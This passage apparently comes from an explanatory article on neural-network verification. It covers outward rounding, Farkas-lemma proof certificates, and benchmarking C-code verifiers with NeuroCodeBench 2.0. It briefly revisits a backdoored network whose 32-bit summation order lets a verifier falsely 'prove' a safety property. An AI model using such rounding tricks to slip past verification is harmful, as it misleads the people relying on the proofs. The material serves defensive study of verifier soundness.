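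This connects the network's behaviour to a claim that doctors care about, but it relies on a model that treats the body as a single volume, which Sirman and colleagues chose partly because it makes verification manageable. A network that never gave any drug would also satisfy the inequality, so the proof rules out overdoses but not undertreatment. Rocq also accepts Marabou's verdict as an axiom, so if that verdict were wrong, the final theorem would be unproven and Rocq would not detect the error.

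### Rounding outwards

A verifier can protect its bounds from its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the range always contains the real-valued result. This takes extra computation, widens the bounds slightly, and may restrict the hardware. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU, but they don't extend the claim to the GPU it uses for larger networks. Exact solvers avoid rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that exact or conservative mixed-integer solvers had limited performance and that nobody had applied them to neural networks.

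Outward rounding doesn't guarantee that a verifier's ranges include what the deployed program computes. In the backdoor above, a verifier that works from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic puts 2^24 + 1 between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, so it puts s between 0 and 2 and can't prove that d is 0. If it subtracts first, it finds that s is exactly 1 and "proves" that d is 0. Both ranges for s are correct for the real-valued network, but only the wider one includes the value the program computes.

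*No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval bounds cover the deployed result if the verifier can identify which orders of addition produce the smallest and largest values. This is a demanding condition, since even ten numbers can be added two at a time in more than 34 million ways.

A textbook error bound holds for every order of summation. For a sum of n terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about (n - 1)/2^24 times the sum of the terms' absolute values. For 784 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, that is about 0.005. The bound allows an error of about 4 in the backdoor's sum, so a verifier that used it would correctly return "unknown". But these allowances build up from layer to layer and can turn a proof into an "unknown" on a network without a backdoor too. The bound also applies only to ordinary sums, and some fast convolution methods rearrange the calculation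 more thoroughly. Jia and Rinard say that existing methods should extend to these, though nobody had yet shown how well that would work.

Another option is to convert the network to integer or fixed-point arithmetic, where additions give the same result in any order as long as no value overflows. The conversion changes the network's function, so the proof has to be about the converted network. Verifying such networks can also be harder in the worst case than verifying ordinary ones.

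### Proof certificates

A verifier can back up its proof with evidence that a separate, much simpler program checks. For linear constraints, Farkas' lemma guarantees that such evidence exists. It states that a list of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative multiples of them add up to an impossible statement, such as 0 ≥ 0.5.

Take the case of the example network at r = 1 in which both neurons are active. Four inequalities are enough:

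| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5 | class B ties or wins | 1 |
| x1 + x2 - a1 ≥ 0 | neuron 1 is active | 1 |
| x1 - x2 - a2 ≥ 0 | neuron 2 is active | 1 |
| -x1 ≥ -1 | the domain | 2 |

After multiplication, the left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 0.5. No input can satisfy 0 ≥ 0.5, so this case contains no counterexample. The four multipliers are the certificate. They take a solver to find but only a few multiplications and additions to check.

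The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers, and the multipliers don't have to be perfect. If rounding had changed the last one to 1.9, the sum would be 0.1·x1 ≥ 0.6, which is still impossible because x1 is at most 1. If the checker uses exact fractions, rounding in the solver can invalidate a certificate but can't make the checker accept an invalid one.

A proof for a whole network needs a certificate for every case the search closed, and a record of the splits to show that no case is missing. It also needs rules for ReLUs, for example that a neuron whose sum is at most 2 has an output of at most 2. Marabou can produce such proofs.

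The main drawback of proof certificates is their size. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits on average to prove the first ACAS Xu property, and a search of that length ends in roughly as many separate cases. With one multiplier per neuron in each case, the certificates would together contain about 11 million numbers, so researchers have worked on removing unnecessary steps. Each verifier also needs its own code for writing proofs. Zhou and colleagues point out that a proof-producing verifier can't be used to test the soundness of others. NeuralSAT's developers have since published work on generating and checking proofs, and Ladner and colleagues list compulsory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition.

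A certificate shows only that a given list of constraints has no solution. If the checker takes that list from the verifier instead of building it from the network file, it could miss a mistake such as the one about average pooling. The certificate also doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program unless the constraints include it.

### Verifying the program itself

The most direct way to account for rounding in a deployed network is to verify the code that runs it. General software verifiers can analyze C programs with every rounding step included, and Manino and colleagues tested how well eight of them do this for neural networks. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

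The correct verdict for each program is known in advance. Some programs, such as networks that encode logic puzzles, are constructed to have a particular verdict. For others, the verdict was found by trying every possible input, which is feasible for a function of one 32-bit number because there are only about 4.3 billion values.

On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong one on 3 per cent and none on the remaining 86 per cent. About one in five of the verdicts they gave was therefore wrong. Manino and colleagues conclude that the tools can't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

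Giving the verifiers the source code of two mathematical libraries made little difference, although library functions such as tanh were suspected of causing part of the difficulty. Size is a more basic obstacle. An earlier study found that software verifiers could not prove two ways of multiplying matrices equivalent beyond inputs of size 10 × 10 × 10.

Verifying C code is also useful only where that code actually runs, as it might on a small embedded controller. A network that runs on a GPU through a large library would need a separate argument. However, most of the tools did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the first version of the benchmark appeared, and the new version joined the annual software-verification competition in 2026.
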